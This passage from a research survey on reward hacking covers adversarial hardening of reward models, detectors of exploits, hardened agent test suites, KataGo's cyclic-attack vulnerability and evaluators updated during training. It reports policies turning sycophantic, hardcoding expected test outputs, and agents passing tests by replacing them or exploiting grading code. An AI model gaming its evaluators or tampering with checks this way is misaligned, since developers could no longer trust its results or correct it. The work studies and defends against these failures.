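In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) edit an answer slightly and penalize the reward model if the score goes up. This requires neither an adversary policy nor a second reward model. The edits include typos, unrelated sentences pasted into the text, and token swaps chosen with the model's gradients, which estimate how much each swap would raise the score. The training also includes tiny shifts in the numerical representation of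 each token. The method assumes that none of these changes improves an answer, which is nearly always true of typos and stray sentences.

To test the results, they took 300 rejected answers and edited each one until it outscored the preferred answer. The search tried 256 variants per step for up to 512 steps. These are the results for a reward model with 3 billion parameters, with failed searches counted as 512 steps:

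| Attack | Success before | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos and shuffled words | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Plausible words suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |

The last attack wasn't used in training, and it still worked almost every time, though it needed more edits. In a separate test, pasting unrelated sentences into preferred answers raised the score in 2.33 percent of cases before training and 0.03 percent after.

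Protection against one kind of attack often failed to carry over to another. For instance, reward models trained only on shifts in token representations showed no reliable improvement against pasted sentences. Tamber and colleagues also found that a defense can look much stronger than it is when the attack searches less thoroughly. An adversarially trained search engine seemed far safer than it did under the full attack when the attack kept half as many candidates at each step, tried half as many edits on each, and ran for a quarter of the steps.

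Policies trained with the hardened reward models stayed closer to their starting point and did modestly better. At a KL penalty of 0.02, a language model judge preferred their answers 46.1 percent of the time and the ordinary policy's 39.9 percent of the time, with the rest tied.

### A hacker trained against an auditor

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the reward model unchanged and train a small network, the Auditor, as a detector. A policy called the Hacker learns to get high scores without being detected. The Auditor takes as input the reward model's last hidden layer, the list of numbers from which the reward model computes the score, and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuinely good.

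The Auditor needs examples of exploits, but a high-scoring answer from the Hacker may simply be good. Beigi and colleagues rate how suspicious each one is with

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

where $G$ measures how far the answer outscores the one that raters preferred, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected answers. $C$ compares two directions in the hidden layer, from the rejected answer to the preferred one and from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. If they point the same way, $C$ is 1 and the answer isn't suspicious. An answer with $G = 2$ gets $S = 0.2$ if $C = 0.9$, but $S = 1.6$ if $C = 0.2$.

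When they train the final policy, they multiply the reward by $A^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is 2 or 3. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81 percent of its reward and one with $A = 0.2$ keeps 4 percent. The rewards must be positive, because shrinking a negative reward toward zero would raise it.

Beigi and colleagues compared this method with Adv-RM, with an ensemble, and with a reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers. They measured how often a policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed (sycophancy), how long its answers were, and how often it cheated on programming tasks, for example by hardcoding the outputs that the tests expected. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

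| Source of the reward | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Cheating on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Adv-RM did only slightly better than the ensemble, as expected, because it misses errors that the reward models share. The Auditor did best on all three measures, but the policy still cheated on code almost five times as often as before RLHF. Across three models, the remaining cheating rate was between 16 and 22 percent.

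The Auditor's lead over retraining is better explained by the hidden layer, which holds information that the final score discards. On 500 good answers and 500 exploits with similarly high scores, the reward model averaged 0.91 for the good answers and 0.89 for the exploits, while the Auditor's average probabilities were 0.89 and 0.21. The paper instead attributes the lead to the Auditor's checking every answer throughout training, whereas retraining repairs the reward model only once. But the Auditor is also frozen by then, so the product of the two networks is as fixed as any reward model.

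Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, found further evidence for this. They built pairs of a good answer and a version with a planted flaw, such as a fake legal authority, and tested eight open reward models. The models preferred the good answer in 67.5 to 84.1 percent of pairs. For each model, the team then picked the three or four kinds of flaw in law and compliance that the model handled worst. On these harder pairs, the models preferred the good answer only 62 percent of the time on average. Fine-tuning on examples of the same flaws raised this to 70 percent. Without retraining, the team raised it to 86 percent by finding the directions in the hidden layer that separated flawed answers from good ones and removing them from the formula for the score.

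The Auditor learns what a good answer looks like from the same preference data as the reward model. Beigi and colleagues concede that it may miss exploits that resemble what raters preferred or that come from faults in the data. It is also less effective against kinds of exploit it wasn't trained on. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced cheating on code from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6 percent.

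### Pessimistic reward models

A pessimistic reward model gives low scores to the answers an optimizer would pick, unless the preference data support a high one. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train one by minimizing

$$\big[V_r(\pi_{n,r}) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \beta\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that reward model $r$ gives to a policy's answers, $\pi_{n,r}$ is best-of-n with $r$ as the evaluator, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual loss on the preference data. The weight $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty. At each step, the current reward model selects the answer it scores highest out of 64, and training lowers that answer's score relative to the scores of a reference policy's answers. Lowering the score increases $\mathcal{L}$ if the answer resembles ones that raters preferred, but does little to increase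 it if the answer is overrated.

The adversary here is best-of-n, which needs no training. For a given starting policy and $n$, selecting with another reward model cannot give a higher average score under $r$ than selecting with $r$ already does.

Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the resulting policy $\hat\pi$. Suppose that the true reward $r^*$ is one of the functions the reward model can represent, and that all scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any other best-of-n policy $\pi$ that the data cover beats $\hat\pi$ in true reward by at most

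$$\frac{(1+e^{R})^2\,(C_\pi^2+1)\sqrt{6\log(M/\delta)}}{4\sqrt{N}}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons, $M$ measures the variety of functions the reward model can represent, and $C_\pi$ is smaller the better the data cover $\pi$. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Skalse and colleagues. The pessimistic model may still rank some pairs of policies in the wrong order, but the guarantee concerns only the policy that best-of-n ends up with.

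The guarantee is weak in practice. With $R = 5$, the true rewards of two policies can differ by at most 10, but for $\delta = 0.05$ and the most favorable values of $M$ and $C_\pi$, the bound doesn't fall below 10 until there are about 5.6 million comparisons. The first assumption also rules out biased raters, whose choices would train the reward model to learn the wrong function no matter how much data it had.

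Xu and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter models. A language model judged how often a policy's summary beat one written by a person.

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without a KL penalty, training on the ordinary reward model led to a collapse, but training on the pessimistic one did not, even though the policy moved very far from its starting point. However, the pessimistic model's win rate was almost the same as that of an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the pessimistic model did better than the ordinary one with a penalty (98.3 versus 91.8 percent). The experiments did not include a search for exploits in the pessimistic model by other means.

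### Repairing test suites

The same loop works for programs that check an agent's work. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, used a fairly weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, to harden 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line. They first moved grading to a separate environment so that agents couldn't tamper with the checks directly. Then one copy of the model, with full access to the grading code, looked for ways to pass without doing the task, and another copy patched each hole. A patch counted only if known honest solutions still passed and a new attempt at the task succeeded.

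They then had a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, attack the results. The figures are percentages of attempts:

| State of the tests | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed without seeing the code | Attacks that succeed after reading the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate grading only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, based on up to 15 exploits | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
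| Repeated search and repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Repeated repair did better than a single repair based on many exploits, because each patch changed which attacks worked. In one task, an agent could at first pass by replacing the tests. After a patch prevented this, the search found other ways to bypass them. A hardened test suite that stops seven out of eight blind attacks still fails against most attackers who can read it. A measure of residual exploitability therefore has to account for what the attacker knows as well as how long it searches.

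### Rarity and the cost of search

Adversarial training changes the evaluator between rounds, but the policy then trains against the final version, which stays fixed, so the existence theorems still apply. Retraining can still change how many exploits remain and how hard they are to reach.

Making exploits rare is a good defense against best-of-n sampling. If one in a hundred answers from the starting policy is an exploit, a sample of 64 answers contains at least one exploit 47 percent of the time. If retraining the reward model removes 99 percent of the exploits, this falls to 0.6 percent.

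The same reduction helps much less against reinforcement learning. Under the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective with $\beta = 0.05$, an exploit can offset a hundredfold drop in frequency by scoring 0.23 points higher. A real training run can reinforce only the answers it samples, but at 512 answers per step, an exploit with a frequency of one in 10,000 appears about every 20 steps. An exploit with a frequency of one in a billion would take about two million steps to appear by chance.

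Even that may not be enough, because training can approach an exploit gradually. In the gibberish attack, the adversary's scrambled answers averaged −18 points at the start, and only about 1 percent of them beat GPT-5. Each update favored the nonsense that scored slightly higher, and by the end every sample beat GPT-5. To block this search, retraining has to lower the scores of both the intermediate answers and the final exploit.

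## Repeated hardening of Go programs against new attacks

Adv-RM stopped once its own attack no longer worked. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues ran a stricter test on KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. They tried three ways of hardening such a program and trained new adversaries against each hardened program.

### Why Go is a favorable test

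In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a group of connected stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. An adversary has at most 362 options per turn, counting a pass, far fewer than a policy that writes text. The Go program KataGo normally plays well above human level. The rules determine the winner, so researchers can measure an attack's success without a gold model or human judges.

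None of the inevitability theorems applies to Go. It is a finite game in which both players see the whole board, so there is a perfect strategy that no adversary could exploit. Any exploit of a Go program therefore comes from how the program learned.

Given a board position, KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. A search then plays out promising moves and applies the network to the positions that follow. The number of visits measures how much the program searches before each move, and Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits. The part of the network that estimates the chance of winning is a learned evaluator, and the attacks lead the game into positions where its estimates are badly wrong.

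### The cyclic attack

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced the best-known exploit. The adversary builds a small group of stones, and KataGo surrounds it with a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, but its network rates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project website, KataGo's estimate still favors it many moves after it has irreversibly lost.

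This adversary beat KataGo in 97 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 72 percent at 10 million, yet it loses to human amateurs. People can also learn the attack. *Human games*, a page on the same website, records that Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top KataGo bot without computer help. Once someone explains the trick, an amateur can defend against it almost every time.

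The researchers train an adversary by having it play against a frozen copy of the program and learn only from its own moves. The copy starts with very few visits and gets more as the adversary improves. When choosing a move, the adversary runs the program's network to predict the replies. It can query the network on any position but can't see the weights.

### The cost of an attack as a measure

A failed search for exploits doesn't show that none exist. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness by the compute needed to train a successful adversary. For a program $\pi$, this is

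$$C_p(\pi) = \min\big\{\text{training compute of } a \;:\; \Pr[a \text{ beats } \pi] \ge 1-p\big\}$$

where $a$ ranges over adversaries that use no more compute per move than $\pi$ does. With $p = 0.1$, it is the cost of the cheapest adversary that wins at least 90 percent of games. Experiments can give only an upper bound, because a cheaper attack may exist. For $p = 0.5$ there is always a trivial bound, the compute that went into the program itself, since a second copy would win half the games. An attack is therefore informative if it costs much less than the program did.

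The table shows the main results. No program had trained against the adversary listed beside it, and each adversary's compute includes the compute used for the earlier adversaries it was built from.

| Program | Adversary | Program's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no defense) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
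| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another new cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another new cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds of hardening | Last in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of hardening | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds of hardening | Separately trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
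| After nine rounds of hardening | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Transformer network | New cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

### Training on hand-made positions

KataGo learns mostly by playing against itself. In December 2022 its developer, David Wu, set 0.08 percent of these games to start from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting programs defended well against the original adversary.

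Tseng and colleagues then trained two new adversaries against the December 2023 version. One found another cyclic attack. The other found the "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. Normally KataGo could then take one stone back, but the adversary arranges the board so that doing so would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the team's summary of the work, Wu reported that the network's predictions for these positions stay the same when the repetition rule is changed. The rule almost never matters in ordinary games, so the network may not have learned the one case where the rule decides the result.

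In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to the training data. By May, the gift adversary's win rate had fallen from 91 percent to zero and the cyclic adversary's from 65 to 3 percent, each at the same number of visits as before. Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older cyclic adversary to the May version, and the adapted adversary won 56 percent of games even at 65,536 visits. Adapting it took the equivalent of 293 days on one Nvidia V100 chip, about 0.7 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The win rate was still rising when they stopped because further training was taking increasing amounts of compute.

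### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Tseng and colleagues also repeatedly hardened KataGo themselves, starting from the undefended 2022 version. In each of nine rounds, they retrained KataGo with 18 percent of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, then trained the adversary further against the new version.

With enough search, the final program lost only a few percent of games to any adversary it had trained against. It also faced two new adversaries. The first was the ninth and last in the series, which no version of KataGo had trained against, and it won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. The second started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet discovered the cyclic attack, and it never played against the intermediate programs. It developed its own form of the cyclic attack and won 81 percent of games at 512 visits.

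This separately trained adversary used less than 5 percent of the program's compute, but that percentage makes the attack look less demanding than it was, because 21,681 of the program's 28,296 GPU-days went to ordinary training before the hardening began. The new adversary took 1,401 GPU-days, about five times the 282 spent retraining KataGo over nine rounds. Most of the hardening compute went to finding attacks to train on, with the nine adversaries in the series taking 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as the retraining.

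Hardening helped more when the program searched further. At 256 visits, the separately trained adversary was winning over 60 percent of games after about 500 GPU-days, which was less training than the original adversary had needed to beat the undefended program. At 4,096 visits, its win rate stalled at 4 percent. More training might have raised it, since the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. The last adversary in the series shows that the hardened program could still be exploited at that depth.

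The hardening also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended version beat the hardened one in 66 percent of games.

### Replacing the architecture

KataGo's networks were convolutional, so each layer mostly combined information from neighboring points. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a transformer, the architecture behind language models, from scratch through self-play. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals.

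The original adversary beat the transformer in only 2.5 percent of games at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits, so convolution can't be the sole cause of the vulnerability. The attack took a lot of compute, though. The extra training alone used about 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer.

### Known attacks and new ones

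A Go program's resistance to the attacks used in its training is poor evidence that it will resist a newly trained adversary. KataGo learned to beat almost any fixed adversary quickly and with little compute, but adversaries that could adapt to the new version kept winning.

Even when a new attack fails, the program may still be vulnerable. The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did badly against the programs they had trained on when those programs used 16 or more visits. Anyone who stopped hardening then could have concluded that the program was nearly secure. The ninth adversary later beat all three programs, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had got stuck on poor strategies. Adv-RM's last attack could have got stuck in the same way.

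Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might still work if researchers can make attacks easier to find. Wu's comment gives a reason to doubt this. Rings differ in size, in the state of the group inside, in the empty points next to each group and in the fights around them, so there are many possible combinations. An adversary settles on one or two that work, and nothing pushes it to find the others. Each round of hardening therefore supplies many examples of a narrow kind of ring, and the network doesn't generalize well from them, whereas a person can grasp the idea from a few examples.

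### Later defenses

In a March 2026 interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said KataGo now judges the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved", because a large enough ring with the right combination of features can still fool the network.

A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers has shown promise against the old attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated the two kinds of layer and trained the network on human games. They played it against the original cyclic adversary 30 times from each of 24 openings that already contained a ring. The adversary won 24 percent of these games, compared with 70 percent against a purely convolutional network. They didn't train a new adversary against the mixed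 network, though doing so against the pure transformer raised the adversary's win rate from 2.5 to 78 percent.

Tseng and colleagues also proposed training against a varied population of opponents, since self-play alone may never expose a program's weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two such methods, league training and policy-space response oracles (PSRO), in a different two-player game. Both generally made the trained policies harder to exploit than a policy trained without an opponent. But when the researchers froze each policy and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent's progress leveled off, the opponent always won more than half of the games.

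Since these attacks, KataGo's training log has listed much stronger networks, up to April 2026, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* describes a later release built on transformers. No defense that researchers have tested against a newly trained adversary has withstood it. Nobody appears to have published such a test of these newer networks, so it is unknown whether they would.

### How far the results apply to reward models

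In some respects reward models are harder to defend than Go programs. The rules of Go determine who won, so every successful attack gives the program a reliable training example. Adv-RM has no such rules to rely on and can only infer which answers are bad.

Errors also do harm sooner in a reward model than in KataGo. A wrong estimate in KataGo does harm only if it survives the search and leads to a lost game, while a policy receives an overestimated score as its reward immediately. Most reward models also score an answer in a single pass, which is closer to KataGo with one visit than with thousands, and every hardened version was vulnerable at one visit. A judge model that reasons before giving a score may gain some of the protection that KataGo gets from search.

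Other differences make the Go results look too pessimistic about RLHF. The Go adversaries were such weak players that they could win only through exploits, while an RLHF policy can also raise its score by writing better answers. Bukharin and colleagues found that ordinary training against a reward model produced far fewer exploits than a dedicated search did. The Go adversaries could also consult the program's network before every move. An RLHF policy gets a score for each answer it writes, so it makes a great many queries, but it usually can't test alternatives on the reward model first. A KL penalty restricts the policy further.

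All of these win-rate tests used a frozen program, so they can't show how an evaluator that kept changing during optimization would fare. The closest case involves the cyclic adversary that beat the December 2023 version. For about four months, the researchers periodically switched its opponent to the latest KataGo release. KataGo was then still training on hand-made cyclic positions, but not on this adversary's games, and the adversary kept up with the changes. Its win rate fell sharply only after Wu added positions from its games to KataGo's training data.

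## Updating the evaluator as the policy changes

The theorems assume a fixed evaluator. Online updates break that assumption by retraining the evaluator on the policy's current answers. Each new version still ranks some pairs of policies in the wrong order, though not necessarily the same pairs as the version before. An exploit is rewarded only until an update lowers its score, so the outcome depends on whether training spreads exploits through the policy's answers faster than updates remove them.

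### The race between exploits and updates

Suppose that one in 10,000 of a policy's answers is an exploit of a certain kind, and that each training step raises the odds of such an answer by 10 percent. After $t$ steps, the share $p_t$ satisfies

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,(1.1)^t$$

and exploits make up half of all answers after about 97 steps. Suppose also that developers label 1,000 of the policy's answers at each update, and that the update can repair the evaluator only if some exploits are among them.

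| Steps before the first update | Share of answers that are exploits | Exploits expected among 1,000 labeled answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | 0.7 |
| 50 | 1.2% | 12 |
| 100 | 58% | 580 |

An update after 100 steps comes too late. An update after 20 steps misses the exploit about half the time because the exploit is still so rare, but the next update, at step 40, almost certainly catches it. Updating every 20 steps is therefore frequent enough, but it requires five times as many labels as updating every 100 steps.

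The long-run outcome depends on how many kinds of exploit there are. If there are 20, and each update permanently repairs one without creating another, the policy has nothing left to exploit after 20 updates. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that some wrongly ranked pairs of policies would normally remain, but only finitely many kinds of exploit may be large enough to matter.

If new kinds of exploit keep appearing, or if retraining undoes earlier repairs, the evaluator will always need more updates. Updating more often then makes each exploit rarer, but only while the updates continue. The number of repairs needed also depends on how broadly each one generalizes. In Go, retrained versions of KataGo kept losing to new variants of the cyclic attack.

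### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, recorded such a race as it happened. Their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model alone and subtracts penalties that change during training:

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5\,k_t(x,y)$$

Here $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score and $k_t$ is the number of penalties in force at step $t$ that the answer triggers. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers, looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to score highly, and adds at most one penalty. A smaller model checks every answer against the list of penalties. A penalty stays in force until no sampled answer triggers it.

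They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to patients as a counselor and writing short stories. They estimated true quality with a separate benchmark for each task.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counseling | With changing penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
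| Stories | With changing penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

With the reward model alone, the share of counseling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 percent, and by the end almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. With Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as fast until a penalty for it took effect. The penalties reduced the later decline in quality but didn't eliminate it.

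In counseling, the method found 20 habits in 200 steps. The rarer ones disappeared within a few steps of being penalized, while the most common ones persisted at low rates until the end. A penalty of 0.5 still leaves an incentive if the habit raises the reward model's score by more than 0.5. The list of active penalties tended to grow, and 200 steps are too few to show whether it would have stopped. Baldo and colleagues also retrained the reward model on these habits. A policy trained against the new model alone still hacked it, so other habits must have been available.

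### Retraining in rounds

The more common form of updating retrains the reward model itself. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this with the gold-reward method. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts.
2. The gold model picks the better answer in each pair.
3. A new reward model trains on these choices, possibly together with those from earlier rounds.
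4. The policy trains against the new reward model for 6,000 steps.

They ran four rounds with a policy of 410 million parameters, reward models of 70 or 160 million, and a gold model of 7 billion. The KL penalty was very weak, at 0.0001. They compared several options for each of three design choices:

| Design choice | Options | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only, a sample of fixed size from all rounds, or all rounds pooled | All rounds pooled |
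| Reward | Latest reward model, the mean or minimum of all the models' scores, or an average of their weights | Little difference with the smaller reward models |
| Starting policy for each round | The original policy, the latest policy, or a blend | The original policy |

With pooled data and a restart from the original policy, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed in every round, though gains were small after the third. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance for all three ways of choosing the data. Some overoptimization remained after four rounds under every design.

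Pooling gives the last reward model four times as many comparisons as the first, and Gao and colleagues had found that more data reduces overoptimization. But reward models trained only on the latest round's 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, so fresh comparisons help even when their number doesn't increase.

Starting each round from the latest policy worked badly. If a policy had overoptimized in an early round, its answers lost variety, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had been updated. Blending the latest policy with its starting point gave steady improvement on average but didn't fix the worst runs.

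Restarting from the original policy avoids this problem, but then only the data carry over between rounds. As in Adv-RM, the final policy trains against a frozen reward model, so the existence theorems still apply. The earlier policies take the place of Adv-RM's adversaries, except that they are trained to get high scores rather than to find errors.

### Repairing a hand-written reward

In many control problems, a designer can write down a reward that is right in most situations and badly wrong in a few. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the designer's formula and learns a correction to it:

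$$\hat r_{t+1} = r_{\text{proxy}} + g_t$$

In each round, a policy trains on the current reward. Raters then compare its behavior with that of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations, and the correction $g_t$ trains on all the comparisons so far.

A comparison usually doesn't determine which behavior's reward to correct. Suppose raters prefer behavior A to behavior B, but the formula gives A 3 points and B 5. Either adding 3 points to A or subtracting 3 from B would fix the order. The method favors subtracting points from B, because hand-written rewards usually fail by giving too many points to something undesirable. Where the formula already ranks behaviors as the raters do, the training loss keeps the correction close to zero. Both tendencies weaken over the rounds, so the correction can eventually take whatever form fits the comparisons.

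The method was tested on four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and watering tomatoes in a small grid world. In the traffic task, the original formula rewards average speed, and the trained cars learn to block the on-ramp so no other cars can merge. Policies trained on the repaired rewards beat the reference policy on all four tasks, and no competing method did better within the number of comparisons allowed.

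If the policy is the same in two successive rounds, its true value is also guaranteed to be at least that of the reference policy. The proof uses regret, the value that a piece of behavior loses compared with the best possible choices. If the reference policy were truly better, at least one of its runs would have less true regret than one of the trained policy's runs, and the raters would prefer it. To match that preference, the repaired reward would have to assign the reference run less regret too. This is impossible because the trained policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its runs have zero regret, the minimum, under that reward.

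This argument needs strong conditions:

- Raters always prefer the behavior with less regret, without mistakes.
- Both policies have finitely many possible runs, and raters compare every run of one with every run of the other.
- The repaired reward agrees with every comparison, and the policy is optimal for it.

The experiments used noisy preferences based on total reward, so they don't meet these conditions. The theorem also doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing, or that it will end up much better than the reference. A separate theorem limits the total loss over all rounds, but it applies to a version that explores more widely than the one tested. Once the repairs stop, the reward no longer changes, and in the insulin task, training longer on this final reward eventually made the policy worse.

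### Updating at every step

The evaluator can be updated as often as every training step. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this for mathematics problems with known answers. Its evaluator is a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters, which scores the policy's solution given the problem and the correct answer. At each step, the policy writes 16 solutions per problem and trains on the reward model's scores. The reward model then trains on one good and one bad solution to each problem.

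A simple program picks the good solution by extracting the final answer and comparing it with the correct one. On a benchmark, 345 of the 360 solutions it accepted were right, a precision of 96 percent. But it accepted only 345 of the 549 correct solutions, a recall of 63 percent, because it often fails to extract answers in an unusual format. Hong and colleagues therefore use it only to choose good examples, where it is reliable, and use the reward model to score everything else.

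Another language model makes the bad example by rewriting the good solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the program has to reject the result. Rejection doesn't by itself show that a solution is wrong, since 28 percent of the solutions that the program rejected on the benchmark were correct. The check works only because the rewriting model has been told to introduce an error.

With a frozen reward model, accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of problems, fell from 58 percent to below 52 around step 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum of 1. With updates, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. These are the final results for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy:

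| Source of the reward | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.6% |
| Frozen reward model | 29.7% |
| Answer-checking program alone | 57.6% |
| Reward model updated at every step | 58.1% |

The updated reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed at about 89.7 percent throughout training, close to the frozen model's 89.4 percent, but the policy exploited only the frozen model. The outcome of training can depend on a small part of the space of possible solutions, and a fixed test may not include that part.

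Using the checking program alone also avoided a collapse, and it came within half a point of the full method. The updates prevented the damage that the reward model would otherwise have done, but most of the improvement was available from the program that supplied the labels.

### Discriminators in music and video

A discriminator is a network that learns to tell a policy's outputs from a collection of real examples. It needs no new judgments of quality, because every output's label follows from where it came from. Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained one alongside a policy that plays chords to a live melody. A fixed reward for harmony had taught earlier policies to repeat a few safe chords. The discriminator adds a second reward,

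$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\log(1 - D)$$

where $D$ is its estimate of the probability that a person composed the chords. Repetitive chords are easy to recognize as the policy's, so they earn little.

Updating the evaluator too fast can be as harmful here as updating it too slowly. If the discriminator recognizes everything the policy plays, all outputs get almost no reward, and the reward barely distinguishes better outputs from worse ones. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator therefore trains once for every five policy updates. After that, it trains only when the average reward it has recently given the policy exceeds 1, which corresponds to $D$ of about 0.63. Otherwise it stays fixed while the policy trains.

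In simulation, removing the discriminator left harmony strong but reduced the variety of chords. Twelve experienced musicians also played with the new system and an earlier one. They rated the new system significantly higher for speed of adaptation and for their sense of control. One complained that with the earlier system, "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". The two systems also differed in their training data, so the simulation is clearer evidence of the discriminator's effect.

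In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found that updating alone isn't enough to prevent exploitation. They trained a video generator against a reward model that scores unfinished videos in the generator's internal representation, and the generator can exploit such a model very quickly. When the reward model was frozen and nothing held the generator near its training data, the videos blurred by step 15 and collapsed by step 100.

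The reward model was then updated on the generator's latest videos. The generator's score on a measure of how many videos contain real movement rose from 68 to between 84 and 90, depending on the learning rate. It then fell to between 17 and 19 as the generator came to produce nearly motionless clips. These clips scored well on frame-to-frame consistency, so some benchmark scores rose while the movement score fell.

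The version that worked changed the generator's goal. In the failed runs, the generator had to reach a score of 0.9, but the reward model gave both real and generated videos about 0.55, so every training step kept pushing the generator toward a score it couldn't reach. In the final version, the generator only has to match the score of a real video for the same prompt. Training stops pushing the score up once it does, which happened on 44 percent of steps in one analysis. Another term keeps the features of generated videos close to those of real ones.

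This anchored version still scored 87 for movement at step 600, although image quality had fallen from 67.9 to 64.4. Su and colleagues found that the slower of the two failed runs had collapsed by step 750, so a longer anchored run would have been a stronger test.

The music discriminator trains less often than its policy, while the video reward model trains ten times for every generator update. Both projects use a fixed collection of human-made work, and the policy loses reward if it drifts away from that work.

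### Where the labels come from

Every update needs labels, and in all of these methods something fixed supplies them.

| Work | When the evaluator changes | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Baldo and colleagues | Up to once every five steps | The reward model and the language models that write and apply the penalties |
| Wolf and colleagues | After each round of 6,000 steps | The gold model |
| *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* | After each round | A simulated rater who knows the true reward |
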